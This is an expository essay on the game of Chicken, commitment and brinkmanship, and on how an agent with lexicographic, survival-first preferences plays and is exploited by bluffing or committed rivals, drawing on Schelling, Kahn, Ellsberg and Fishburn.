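# Games of chicken and brinkmanship against agents that always swerve to survive

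## The game of Chicken, commitment and brinkmanship

Chicken is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes conflicts in which each side wants the other to give way, but both face ruin if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. The first to swerve is the "chicken" and loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. Political scientists use the game to study crises between states, and biologists use it, under the name hawk–dove, to study fights between animals over territory or food.

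The usual analysis of Chicken assumes that both players fear the crash but will run some risk of it to win. The case is harder when one player puts its own survival above every other aim, and so accepts no added risk, and the other player knows this. The ideas that help predict how such a player will fare come from economists and strategists who developed them, mostly during the Cold War, for players willing to take some risk.

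### From the road to nuclear strategy

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell brought the game of Chicken into the debate on nuclear weapons in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). He criticized the policy of John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State under Eisenhower, who had praised the skill of going to the verge of war without getting into one. Adlai Stevenson, a political opponent of Dulles, had probably coined the word "brinkmanship" for this policy in 1956. Russell compared it to a sport played by delinquent boys, but noted that the boys risked only their own lives. He blamed both the American and Soviet governments for playing. He thought they might get through a few rounds unharmed, but that sooner or later leaders on each side would fear losing face more than annihilation.

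Russell meant the comparison as a condemnation, but two American strategists analysed the same game. Thomas Schelling, an economist, asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) how a threat can work when carrying it out would ruin the side that made it. Herman Kahn, a physicist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, described escalation in *On Escalation* (1965) as a "competition in risk-taking" and compared it with Chicken. Kahn shared some of Russell's worry. A July 1965 review in The New York Review of Books quotes his warning that the probability of war from Chicken "played once too often" may be very high.

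### Payoffs and equilibria

Each driver chooses to swerve or go straight without knowing what the other will do. If only one swerves, the driver who went straight wins and gets +1, while the one who swerved loses whatever the contest was about and gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −D, where D is the crash cost. In the table, the first driver's payoff comes before the comma and the second driver's after it.

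| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | +1, −1 | −D, −D |

The contest is Chicken only if D is greater than 1, so that a crash is worse than yielding. With a smaller D, a driver would rather crash than yield and would go straight whatever the other did. The payoffs represent how a player weighs gambles, so D measures how much risk of a crash the player would accept for a win more than it measures physical damage. An ordinary player has a large but finite D, which means that the player considers a crash terrible but would accept some small chance of it for some gain.

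A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Chicken has two in which neither driver randomises, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The swerving driver would get −D instead of −1 by going straight, and the other would get 0 instead of +1 by swerving. Two swerving drivers are not in equilibrium, since either could get +1 instead of 0 by going straight. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and nothing in the table favours either equilibrium. Most tactics in Chicken are attempts to settle which one occurs.

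There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability p. Going straight then brings +1 with probability 1 − p and −D with probability p, for an average of (1 − p) − pD. Swerving brings an average of −p. A driver has reason to randomise only if the two averages are equal:

(1 − p) − pD = −p, which gives p = 1/D.

If both players have the same crash cost D, each goes straight with probability 1/D and they crash with probability 1/D². For D = 10, each goes straight 10% of the time and 1% of plays end in a crash. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lecture notes for students of international politics, works through the same payoffs with D = 5. Each side escalates with probability 20%, so disaster follows in 4% of cases, both sides hold back in 64%, and one side submits in 32%. Each player's average payoff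 is −0.2, or −1/D in general, which is slightly worse than if both had agreed to swerve.

Slantchev regards the mixed equilibrium as the reasonable prediction for a serious crisis. The prediction is more awkward when the two sides differ, because each driver's probability p of going straight has to make the *other* driver indifferent between going straight and swerving. That probability therefore depends on how bad a crash would be for the opponent, not on how bad it would be for the driver.

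### Commitment

A driver can try to win by announcing that he will never swerve, but the announcement alone does little to convince his opponent. If the opponent holds course anyway, the driver must choose between −1 for swerving and −D for crashing, and he will want to swerve. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the reprint of a lecture from March 1959, describes this as a built-in implausibility of threats, because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or even be irrational. Ellsberg listed four ways around the problem. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational himself.

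Binding oneself is the most straightforward of these. In Chicken, a commitment is an act that removes one's own option of giving way and that the other side can observe. Most later writers use Kahn's example, in which one driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window once the cars are at speed. He can no longer swerve, so the opponent alone chooses between −1 and −D, and swerves. Kahn immediately added that the trick wins if the opponent is watching, but that the driver is in serious trouble if the opponent is looking elsewhere or has just thrown out his own wheel.

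Slantchev illustrates commitment with an army that burns the bridge behind it. With D = 5, a player who burns the bridge first, in full view of the opponent, gets +1, because the opponent's best reply is to back down. The same player could expect only −0.2 from the mixed equilibrium. The gain comes entirely from having fewer options, contrary to the intuition that more choice can never hurt.

A commitment works only if it is irreversible and the opponent can see it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet side builds a doomsday device that will go off automatically after an attack, but it cannot deter the Americans because they have not yet been told about it. The opponent also has to believe the constraint is real. Slantchev gives the example of a president who says that Congress ties his hands, speaking to a dictator who cannot imagine a legislature doing so. An opponent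 who expects a commitment may also try to avoid receiving it, as a child does by pretending not to hear.

The danger that both drivers will throw out their steering wheels is just as practical. Whoever commits first gains the advantage, so both sides have reason to hurry, and each may commit before learning that the other already has. Slantchev points to the mobilisation plans of 1914, which governments could hardly stop once they were under way. Each government feared being the one that had waited.

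A less drastic move leaves the opponent with the last chance to avoid disaster. In Slantchev's stylised account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States could attack the Soviet missile sites or blockade the island. The Soviet Union would have fought back if attacked. A blockade stopped short of fighting and left the Soviet Union to decide whether to run it, knowing that the United States would then respond with force. Both governments were willing to fight if necessary, and the one that did not have to make the next move had the advantage.

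Feigned or real madness can serve the same purpose as a missing steering wheel. Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of his writings, includes his sketch of a bargainer who says that one of the two has to be reasonable, and that "it is not going to be me, so it has to be you". A player who convinces the opponent of this has in effect removed his own option of giving way. Kahn did not think a democratic alliance could use this method.

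### Brinkmanship

Throwing away the wheel makes a crash certain unless the opponent swerves. When the crash is a nuclear war, such a threat is hard to believe and very dangerous to commit to. Schelling proposed an alternative, "the threat that leaves something to chance". One side takes a step that makes disaster somewhat more likely, through accident, misunderstanding or the confusion of a crisis, and leaves the risk in place until somebody gives way. Brinkmanship is the practice of pressuring an opponent by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

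Brinkmanship works only if the loss of control is real. If the side that created the danger could always step in at the last moment, it would, and the opponent, knowing this, would not believe the threat. Brinkmanship does not require anyone to choose the crash. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still send ships into a confrontation where a nervous captain could start one. The government chooses how much risk to create but does not control whether war follows. Under a full commitment, by contrast, the crash is certain unless the opponent yields.

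Slantchev introduces the idea with an altered game of chess. Besides a win, a loss or a draw, the game can end in disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. For example, both might have to pay a heavy fine to a third party. If a known position always triggers disaster, careful players will stop one move short of it, and the skill lies in leaving the final move to the opponent. If the position instead only requires an umpire to throw a die, with disaster on a six, a player can enter it on purpose and, if no six comes up, leave the opponent to decide whether the game is worth another throw.

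In a passage of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that Wohlstetter reproduces, Kahn suggested that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage.

### Critical risk

Ellsberg's lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* sets up a way to work out how large the risk must be before the opponent gives way. According to his list of papers, *Decision Theory*, he gave it in 1959 at the Lowell Institute in Boston, as part of a series called *The Art of Coercion*. The lecture describes a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can accept the refusal or punish it. The threatener must make punishment "sufficiently plausible", and how plausible it must be depends on what the victim stands to gain and lose.

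Later writers on crises call the threshold the victim's critical risk, or resolve, and commonly trace the notion to Ellsberg. It is the highest probability of a crash at which a player still does no worse by standing firm than by yielding. On the payoff scale of Chicken it can be worked out in two lines. Yielding brings −1 for certain. Standing firm brings −D with probability q, the risk of the crash, and otherwise +1, if the opponent then gives way. Standing firm is no worse as long as

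(1 − q) − qD ≥ −1, which gives q ≤ 2/(D + 1).

The critical risk is 2/11, or about 18%, for D = 10 and about 0.2% for D = 1000. The next table, calculated from the formulas above, compares the critical risk with the figures for the mixed equilibrium between two players with the same D.

| Crash cost D | Chance that each goes straight (1/D) | Chance of a crash (1/D²) | Critical risk 2/(D + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
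| 5 | 20% | 4% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 1000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.2% |

Critical risk is roughly twice 1/D when D is large. This is because a driver who swerves in the simultaneous game loses nothing if the other swerves too, whereas critical risk applies once the opponent has already made a demand and is pressing it, so yielding always gives −1. The player therefore has more to lose by yielding and will accept a greater risk of a crash.

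A single throw of the umpire's die carries a risk of one in six, or about 17%. A player with D = 10 would accept one throw if he expected the opponent to give way afterwards, because his average payoff would be about −0.83, slightly better than the −1 he would get by yielding. A player with D = 1000 would yield before the throw, even if the risk were only 1%.

Robert Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) challenges the idea that the side with the higher critical risk always wins. Powell modelled a crisis under mutually assured destruction as a sequence of moves in which the sides lack full information about each other, to give resolve and critical risk a firmer basis in game theory. Comparing the model with earlier analyses, he found inconsistencies in them, including the claim that the state with the greatest resolve will prevail. Critical risk describes how much risk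 one player would tolerate, but who gives way also depends on what each side believes about the other.

The critical risk stays above zero for every finite D, so an ordinary player can always stand firm against a small enough danger. An opponent who wants a concession has to create more danger than that and share in it. A side without this margin is in the position Kahn described when he wrote, in a passage that the reviewer in The New York Review of Books picked out, that a side desperate to settle without harm or risk of harm "is likely to get a very bad bargain".

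## How an agent that puts survival first plays Chicken

A survival-first agent picks the option with the highest probability of survival and considers everything else, including winning and losing face, only to break exact ties. Its critical risk, the highest chance of a crash it will accept before giving way, is therefore zero. An ordinary player will stand firm if the danger is small enough, however large the finite penalty D for crashing. Even with D = 1,000,000, such a player would accept a risk of about two in a million.

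### Lexicographic preferences

Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes an application by the economist J. S. Chipman, in which an investor first minimizes the probability of ruin and then, among portfolios with the same probability of ruin, picks the one with the highest expected wealth. A survival-first agent chooses the same way, with death in place of ruin and the payoffs of Chicken in place of wealth.

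Chipman's investor violates only one axiom of standard expected utility theory, the Archimedean axiom, which philosophers usually call continuity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, this axiom requires some gamble between A and C, with a real chance of each, to be exactly as good as getting B for certain. The investor still satisfies the theory's other two assumptions. It ranks all gambles consistently, and it satisfies independence, which means that if it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when the same third gamble replaces an equal share of each.

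An agent that satisfies all these axioms behaves as if it gave each outcome a single number and chose the gamble with the highest average. If it violates only the Archimedean axiom, each outcome needs a list of numbers instead. The agent compares two gambles by the average of the first number on the list and moves to the next number only if the averages tie. Blume and colleagues trace the construction to Hausner in 1954. In 1971 Peter Fishburn extended it to infinitely many outcomes, with an extra axiom that keeps the lists finite.

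Describing a survival-first agent's preferences takes two numbers for each outcome. The first is 1 if the agent survives and 0 if it dies, so its average is the probability of survival. The second is the ordinary payoff. The Archimedean axiom is named after a property of ordinary numbers: any positive quantity, added to itself often enough, exceeds any other. This property fails for a survival-first agent, because no number of small gains in payoff outweighs its survival.

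### A life for a penny

A common test of the Archimedean axiom is to let an agent risk its life for a trivial gain. Let A be staying alive with an extra penny, B staying alive without it, and C dying. The axiom implies that, for some probability p below 1, the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If an ordinary player considers death a trillion times as bad as the penny is good, the player is indifferent when the gamble's risk of death is about one in a trillion.

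No probability p makes the survival-first agent indifferent between accepting and refusing a gamble that gives it a penny with probability p and kills it otherwise. It refuses whenever p is below 1, because the gamble lowers its chance of survival, and accepts when p equals 1, because it then gets the penny without risk.

Most people do not behave like this. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, mentions the pedestrian who goes back across a street for a dropped £5 note, although a car might kill him. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, add the driver who does not bother with a seat belt. Neither paper treats such habits as proof that rationality requires the continuity axiom, since someone who refused these risks might still be rational. A common way to defend an axiom is to show that an agent who violates it can end up paying for something it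 could have kept for free. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, a study of this method, there are compelling arguments of this kind for the other axioms of expected utility theory, but only something close to one for continuity.

An agent that refuses every small risk of death can miss out on large gains. Suppose someone offers the agent a dollar to take a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and repeats the offer a million times. Accepting every time would bring a million dollars at a total risk of about one in a million, but a survival-first agent refuses every offer. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss this objection and suggest in reply that refusing may be reasonable in a single case even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. That reply does not defend a survival-first agent, because it refuses as a general policy.

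Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a result that shows where the agent must refuse a trade-off. Take five outcomes, a, b, c, d and e, each somewhat worse than the one before, and suppose that each of the middle three is as good as some gamble between its two neighbours. Then b is as good as a gamble between a and c. We can replace c in that gamble with the equally good gamble between b and d, and then replace d with the gamble between c and e. So b is as good as a compound gamble that includes e. If the worse result has a 10% chance in each of the three gambles, e has a 0.1% chance. If e is death, an agent that accepts this series of apparently harmless trade-offs is willing to risk its life for the improvement from b to a.

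A survival-first agent avoids the conclusion by refusing to accept any risk of death in exchange for a better life. It prefers the certainty of the worst condition in which it is still alive to a gamble between death and the best life available, however good the odds. An opponent can therefore force it to accept very bad terms, as long as those terms leave it alive.

Outside such examples, an agent hardly ever has a riskless option. Staying at home carries some chance of a fatal fire, and going out for food carries some chance of a fatal accident. The survival-first agent therefore compares its chances of survival under each option. It goes out if starving is the greater risk, and it picks up the £5 note only if doing so makes its death no more likely. These chances are almost never exactly equal, so its other aims almost never affect its choice. In practice it maximises its probability of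 survival, making the same choices as an agent that values every outcome in which it lives at 1 and death at 0.

### The best reply

Exact ties can occur in Chicken on paper. The table gives the results for a survival-first agent facing a rival, an opponent willing to accept some risk of the crash to win.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | survives, 0 | survives, −1 |
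| **Agent goes straight** | survives, +1 | dies |

Suppose the rival goes straight with probability q. If the agent swerves, it survives for certain. If it goes straight, it survives with probability 1 − q. For any q above zero, swerving is safer and the agent swerves. If q is exactly zero, both choices are equally safe, the payoffs break the tie, and +1 is better than 0, so the agent goes straight. It goes straight only against a rival who is certain to swerve. (The calculation assumes that swerving is itself safe; concessions that lower the agent's chance of survival change the comparison.)

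An ordinary player who loses D in a crash follows a less strict version of the same rule. It goes straight if q is below 1/D, swerves if q is above 1/D, and is indifferent at 1/D. The survival-first agent is not indifferent at any q, so it never randomises, and the mixed equilibrium disappears. The rival then has a definite best reply to the agent's choice.

Two Nash equilibria remain, one in which the agent swerves and the rival goes straight, and one in which the agent goes straight and the rival swerves. In the second, neither can gain by changing course alone. If the rival went straight, it would crash instead of getting −1, and if the agent swerved, it would get 0 instead of +1 and be no safer. So an agent that puts survival first can, in equilibrium, win a game of Chicken against a rival who is prepared to take risks.

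### How a tremble decides the game

The equilibrium in which the agent wins requires complete certainty that the rival will swerve. But real drivers misread signals, and their hands slip. A "tremble" is game theorists' term for a small probability that a player does something it didn't intend. Reinhard Selten brought the idea into game theory in 1975, as Hammond (1997) reviews in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*. Selten supposed that players choose even inferior strategies with some small positive probability. He then studied the equilibria of the game with these mistakes as their probability shrinks towards zero. An equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if such a sequence of equilibria approaches it.

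Suppose the rival intends to swerve but goes straight by mistake with probability ε > 0. The survival-first agent survives with probability 1 − ε if it goes straight and with probability 1 if it swerves, so it swerves however small ε is. The rival expects this and goes straight. Any such tremble therefore eliminates the equilibrium in which the agent wins, but not the one in which it gives way.

An ordinary player can keep its winning equilibrium when the opponent has a small chance ε of going straight by mistake. If the loss from a crash is D = 100 and ε = 0.1%, going straight yields an average of 0.999 − 0.1, or about +0.9, while swerving yields roughly zero. The player goes straight until ε reaches 1/D, which is 1% here.

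The tremble need not be real, as long as the agent assigns it some probability. An agent that learns from evidence can hardly ever justify assigning exactly zero probability to another driver going straight. The prediction that survival-first agents swerve therefore requires only that swerving is safe and that the agent is less than certain its rival will swerve.

Some game theorists model a slip that a player considers almost impossible with a ranked series of beliefs instead of a small probability. Blume and colleagues explain how such rankings can describe Selten's perfect equilibria. In Chicken, the player's main belief could be that the rival swerves, with a backup belief that the rival goes straight, which the player uses only if the main belief doesn't settle the choice. An ordinary player never needs the backup, because going straight is better under the main belief. A survival-first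 agent ranks its aims as well as its beliefs, and its choice depends on the order in which it applies the two rankings. If it compares both survival and payoffs under the main belief before turning to the backup, it goes straight. If it checks survival under both beliefs before comparing payoffs, it swerves. Only the agent that swerves really puts survival first, since the other accepts an additional way to die for the sake of winning.

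### Why fearing the crash seems to help

The mixed equilibrium between ordinary players suggests the opposite conclusion about caution, because each player goes straight with probability 1/D, where D is the other player's loss from a crash. The table uses this formula to show what happens when the cautious player's loss rises while the rival's stays at 10.

| Cautious player's crash cost | Cautious player goes straight | Rival goes straight | Chance of a crash | Cautious player's average payoff |
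|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 1000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | −0.001 |

The more the cautious player fears a crash, the more often the rival swerves, and the better the cautious player does. The rival's average payoff stays at −0.1 throughout. Anyone who extended the table downwards would conclude that giving survival absolute priority is a great advantage in Chicken.

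But the rival in this table has no reason to go straight so rarely. Against a player who goes straight 10% of the time, a rival with a crash cost of 10 does equally well by swerving and by going straight. It goes straight only 0.1% of the time in the last row because the cautious player would otherwise stop randomising, which would break the equilibrium. If the rival went straight slightly more often, the cautious player would swerve every time, and the rival could then win every time.

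Suppose trembles keep each driver's probability of going straight at or above ε = 1%, however hard they try to swerve. A cautious player who loses 10 in a crash can still be in any of the three equilibria of Chicken, including the one in which it wins. If it loses 1000 instead, it would be willing to go straight only against a rival who did so at most 0.1% of the time. No rival can go straight that rarely, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which the cautious player always tries to swerve and the rival goes straight. In general, once a player's loss from a crash exceeds 1/ε, fear of the crash no longer helps it, and the only equilibrium is the one in which it loses. A survival-first agent is past that point however small ε is.

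The argument also works for ordinary players for whom a crash is a very large but finite loss, so it avoids a criticism that the economist Heller made of a 2008 result by Demichelis and Weibull. In that result, players with a slight aversion to lying, ranked below all their other aims, end up with the efficient outcome of a coordination game. Heller traced the result to the discontinuity of such preferences and questioned whether discontinuity is a reasonable assumption in evolutionary models. In Chicken, the prediction of swerving still holds without the discontinuity, provided the loss from a crash is large compared with the rarity of mistakes.

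If we ignore trembles and let the cautious player's loss from a crash grow without limit, the mixed equilibrium approaches strategies in which the rival always swerves and the cautious player goes straight 10% of the time. But against a rival certain to swerve, a survival-first agent would go straight every time and get +1.

*Evolutionary stability and lexicographic preferences* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2003) calls a pair of strategies a "limit Nash equilibrium" of a game with lexicographic preferences if equilibria of nearby games with continuous preferences approach it. Every Nash equilibrium of the lexicographic game is also a limit Nash equilibrium, but some limit Nash equilibria, including the strange pair in Chicken, are not Nash equilibria.

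Samuelson and Swinkels also compare two definitions of evolutionary stability, the ability of an established strategy to resist a small group of newcomers who play differently. One definition lets preferences become lexicographic before the group of newcomers shrinks to nothing, and the other reverses the order. Order matters similarly in Chicken with trembles. The equilibrium in which the cautious player wins survives if mistakes become vanishingly rare while the harm from a crash stays fixed, but not if the harm grows while the probability of mistakes stays fixed. The second order describes real contests better, because an agent can adopt an absolute priority by design or conviction, but nobody can eliminate accidents.

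### Two survival-first agents

When both drivers put survival first, each will go straight only if the other is certain to swerve. Without trembles (accidental moves), there are again two Nash equilibria, each with one driver going straight and the other swerving. The drivers have the same preferences, so which one wins is arbitrary.

If drivers sometimes tremble, doing the opposite of what they intend, there is always some chance that the other driver will go straight, so swerving is the safer choice for both. Both intending to swerve is the only equilibrium, however small the trembles are, so neither can win on purpose. If each slips 1% of the time, they crash in one play out of 10,000, and one of them wins by accident in about 2% of plays. Apart from the rare crash, each gets an average payoff close to 0, and neither exploits the other.

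Once the trembles are gone, two swerving drivers are no longer in equilibrium. Each could be certain that the other would swerve, and would go straight to gain the +1. This cannot happen with ordinary players. Their payoffs change gradually with probabilities, so the limit of equilibria with smaller and smaller mistakes is also an equilibrium without mistakes. A survival-first agent's ranking of its options changes abruptly when the probability of a crash reaches zero. Two such agents therefore keep swerving only while each has some doubt about whether the other will swerve, and an agent that could remove that doubt would have a reason to go straight.

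Both drivers swerving is also a limit equilibrium in Samuelson and Swinkels's sense. If both players lose the same finite amount D in a crash, each goes straight with probability 1/D in the mixed equilibrium, which approaches zero as D grows. Trembles and rising crash losses therefore lead to the same prediction, that both players swerve, even though this is not a Nash equilibrium.

In *Negative results in the theory of games with lexicographic utilities*, Quesada (2003) finds the same kind of problem in other games. Some games with successive moves have Nash equilibria but no perfect or sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each player must act sensibly, on consistent beliefs, even at points that the equilibrium never reaches. Some games with simultaneous moves have Nash equilibria but no proper equilibrium, a stricter version of perfect equilibrium in which worse mistakes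 must be much rarer than milder ones.

Chicken between two survival-first agents is a small example of the same problem. Trembles rule out both of its Nash equilibria, and the outcome they support instead is not a Nash equilibrium. If a perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, the game has no perfect equilibrium.

Quesada also describes two games that reduce to the same table of strategies and payoffs but share no sequential equilibrium. For players with lexicographic preferences, a table may therefore omit information needed to predict play, such as the order of moves.

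### A game with no equilibrium at all

Chicken has Nash equilibria when a survival-first agent plays it, but some games with lexicographic utilities have none. In 1954 the mathematician R. M. Thrall declared such utilities "perfectly satisfactory for game theory", and several later writers repeated the claim. Fishburn admitted in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1972) that Thrall's argument had convinced him too, and then refuted it with a zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) in which two players have two strategies each. This game has no equilibrium, although John von Neumann had proved that with ordinary preferences every finite two-player zero-sum game has one if the players may randomise.

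The following story illustrates Fishburn's game, which consists only of numbers. A smuggler lands in the northern or southern harbour, and a patrol captain guards one of the two. The smuggler faces execution if they meet in the north, faces a fine if they meet in the south, and escapes if they miss each other. As a survival-first agent, the smuggler minimises the probability of execution and considers the fine only to break ties. The captain's preferences are exactly the reverse. In each pair below, the first number represents execution and takes priority, and the second represents the fine.

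| | Smuggler lands north | Smuggler lands south |
|---|---|---|
| **Captain guards north** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Captain guards south** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the captain guards the north with probability a and the smuggler lands there with probability p, the chance of execution is ap and the chance of a fine is (1 − a)(1 − p). An equilibrium would need values of a and p from which neither wants to move, and there are none:

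- If p is above zero, the captain can raise the chance of execution by guarding the north more often, so a must be 1.
- If a is 1, the smuggler avoids execution only by never landing in the north, so p must be 0.
- If p is 0, execution is impossible, and the captain turns to the fine and always guards the south, so a must be 0.
- If a is 0, the north is safe and the smuggler escapes by always landing there, so p must be 1, and the circle begins again.

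The captain does not even have a best cautious policy. If he guards the north 1% of the time, he deters the smuggler from landing there and collects the fine in 99% of cases. Guarding it 0.1% of the time raises this to 99.9%. He can always do better by choosing a smaller probability above zero, but if he never guards the north, the smuggler escapes through it. The smuggler does have a best cautious policy, which is always to land in the south, where the worst that can happen is the fine. Fishburn gives other games in which both players have a best cautious policy and there is still no equilibrium, and one in which neither player has such a policy. He concluded that game theory without the Archimedean axiom "is rather barren".

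Fishburn's game has an equilibrium again if execution matters only W times as much as the fine, for some finite W. The captain and the smuggler are then both indifferent between north and south when each chooses the north with probability 1/(W + 1), which is 1% for W = 99. As W grows, this probability shrinks towards zero, and the equilibrium approaches a limit in which both always choose the south. With lexicographic preferences, this limit is not an equilibrium, because the smuggler would switch to the unguarded north. The limit also fails to be an equilibrium in Chicken between two survival-first agents, but Chicken still has other equilibria, while Fishburn's game has none.

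Later work repairs the theory by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. *Non-Archimedean Zero-Sum Games* (Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini, 2021) also allows infinite payoffs, and adapts a standard algorithm to compute equilibria in such games. In one test, changing a single payoff in rock-paper-scissors by an infinitesimal amount moved the equilibrium infinitesimally away from playing each option a third of the time. In Fishburn's game, the method amounts to letting W be infinite, so that each player chooses the north with the infinitesimal probability 1/(W + 1).

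The same device restores the mixed equilibrium of Chicken. The agent assigns an infinite loss D to a crash, and the rival goes straight with probability 1/D. An agent that plays this equilibrium accepts an infinitesimal chance of death in return for a chance to win, so an agent that refuses even that chance of death will still swerve. The rival would also need some way of going straight with a probability smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, even one in a trillion trillion. Hammond remarks that every monetary bet anyone has settled on precisely agreed terms has had odds in ordinary fractions.

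## How a rival exploits predictable swerving by committing itself

A rival that visibly throws away its steering wheel beats an ordinary player as surely as it beats a survival-first agent, since both would rather yield than crash. In Chicken, putting survival first is therefore no extra disadvantage when the rival's commitment is beyond doubt. The agent does worse than an ordinary player when the commitment is doubtful, or when the rival can choose how much to demand.

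### Doubtful commitments

Suppose a rival claims to have thrown away its steering wheel, and the opponent gives the claim probability c of being true. If the claim is false, the rival can still steer and will swerve once it sees that the opponent won't. Standing firm therefore leads to a crash with probability c, and the opponent yields if c is above its critical risk, 2/(D + 1).

A player with D = 10 yields if it thinks the claim is more than 18% likely to be true. With D = 1000, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A survival-first agent, whose critical risk is zero, yields even to a claim it considers 99.999% likely to be false.

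A rival that knows this can bluff instead of binding itself. Ordinary players also yield to some bluffs, but only if enough of the rivals who claim to be committed really are. The threshold implies that a player with D = 10 yields as long as there are fewer than nine bluffs for every two real commitments. The general limit is (D − 1)/2 bluffs for each real commitment, or about 500 for D = 1000. Above that limit, the player stands firm and the bluffers have to swerve. A survival-first agent has no such limit and yields to every bluff unless it can rule out a real commitment completely.

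Reasoning about the rival's incentives doesn't help the agent much either. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, carrying out an extortion threat leaves the extorter worse off than dropping it, so a victim who is certain that the extorter will act sensibly can safely resist. A survival-first agent can hardly ever be that certain.

People sometimes give in to very weak threats too. *The art of blackmail* (2013), Tim Harford's column about Ellsberg's lecture, describes a "little old lady" who walked into a bank in December 1958 with a glass of colourless liquid. Her note said that it was acid and that she had two men with her. The teller handed over a bag of money. When the police arrested her during a second robbery, the glass contained tap water. Another robber passed off a comb in his waistband as a gun, and a third carried out two robberies with only a polite note. Harford points out that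 the money did not belong to the tellers, so they lost little by complying. Banks responded with locks and alarms that staff could not override. An agent that puts survival first complies as readily as the tellers did, even when it is giving up its own property.

Bluffing is also safer for the rival than a real commitment. Slantchev warns that a fully automatic retaliation system turns a false alarm into a certain disaster, because nobody can stop it. A rival that only pretends to have such a system can still back out if something goes wrong. This also benefits the agent, because a rival that doesn't need to bind itself is less likely to cause a crash by accident.

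### How much the rival can demand

In Chicken, the loss from yielding is fixed, but a real rival can often choose how much to demand. Suppose two sides dispute 100 units. Each side's payoff rises by one point per 50 units it gets, from −1 for nothing to 0 for an even split and +1 for everything. The rival demands s units and claims that it has bound itself to cause a crash if it doesn't get them. If the claim is a bluff and the opponent refuses, the rival gives way and the opponent keeps all 100.

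Conceding is worth 1 − s/50 to the opponent, and refusing is worth 1 − c(D + 1) on average. The opponent therefore concedes when s is at most 50c(D + 1). The table shows the largest demand that succeeds at different credences.

| Credence that the rival has bound itself | Ordinary player, D = 10 | Ordinary player, D = 1000 | Survival-first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.06 | 5 | 100 |
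| 0.1% | 0.6 | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At a credence of 1%, a player with D = 10 would give up 5 units but not 6. A rival that wants more has to produce better evidence of its commitment. A survival-first agent would hand over all 100 units, because its own share matters only when its options are equally safe. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion to bargaining over the gains from trade, in which the two sides in effect negotiate how much the victim will hand over. With a survival-first agent there is nothing to negotiate, as long as giving up the units doesn't endanger its life.

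The rival might also demand more than the 100 units in dispute, such as years of unpaid work. Even against a threat that is certain to be carried out, a player with D = 10 would rather crash than concede more than 550 units. A survival-first agent has no such limit, so it can lose more than an ordinary player to the same threat. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, warns that a bargainer may commit himself to a demand that the other side cannot meet, which leads to stalemate. This danger gives a rival some reason to moderate its demands on an ordinary player, but with a survival-first agent it only has to avoid demands that make conceding as dangerous as refusing.

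An agent could try to discourage greedy demands by sometimes rejecting them. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) analyses this tactic in a game between two computer programs that adjust their strategies after each round. One program offers the other either $5 or $2 out of $10 and keeps the rest. The second program can reject the $2 offer, which leaves both with nothing.

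If the second program treats the proposer's strategy as fixed, each adjustment makes it more likely to accept $2, since $2 is better than nothing. Once it accepts more than five times in eight, the proposer earns more from the uneven split. A program that accounts for how the proposer learns can instead accept less often, which gives the proposer a reason to be fair. A survival-first agent cannot use this tactic when a rejection might get it killed, however much better the later offers would be.

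### Schelling's conditions for commitment

Schelling illustrates commitment with a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now lose money by raising his offer, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The buyer's bet with a third party works only if the buyer cannot revoke it, and the seller can see it clearly and learns of it in time. Even an enforceable bet may be revocable, because the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer.

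A rival facing a survival-first agent can largely ignore the first condition, irrevocability. *Commitment Tactics* (2009), a chapter on bargaining theory, describes partial commitments, which a bargainer can revoke by accepting a penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more an ordinary opponent will expect the bargainer to back down. A survival-first agent, however, yields if there is any chance that the rival will not.

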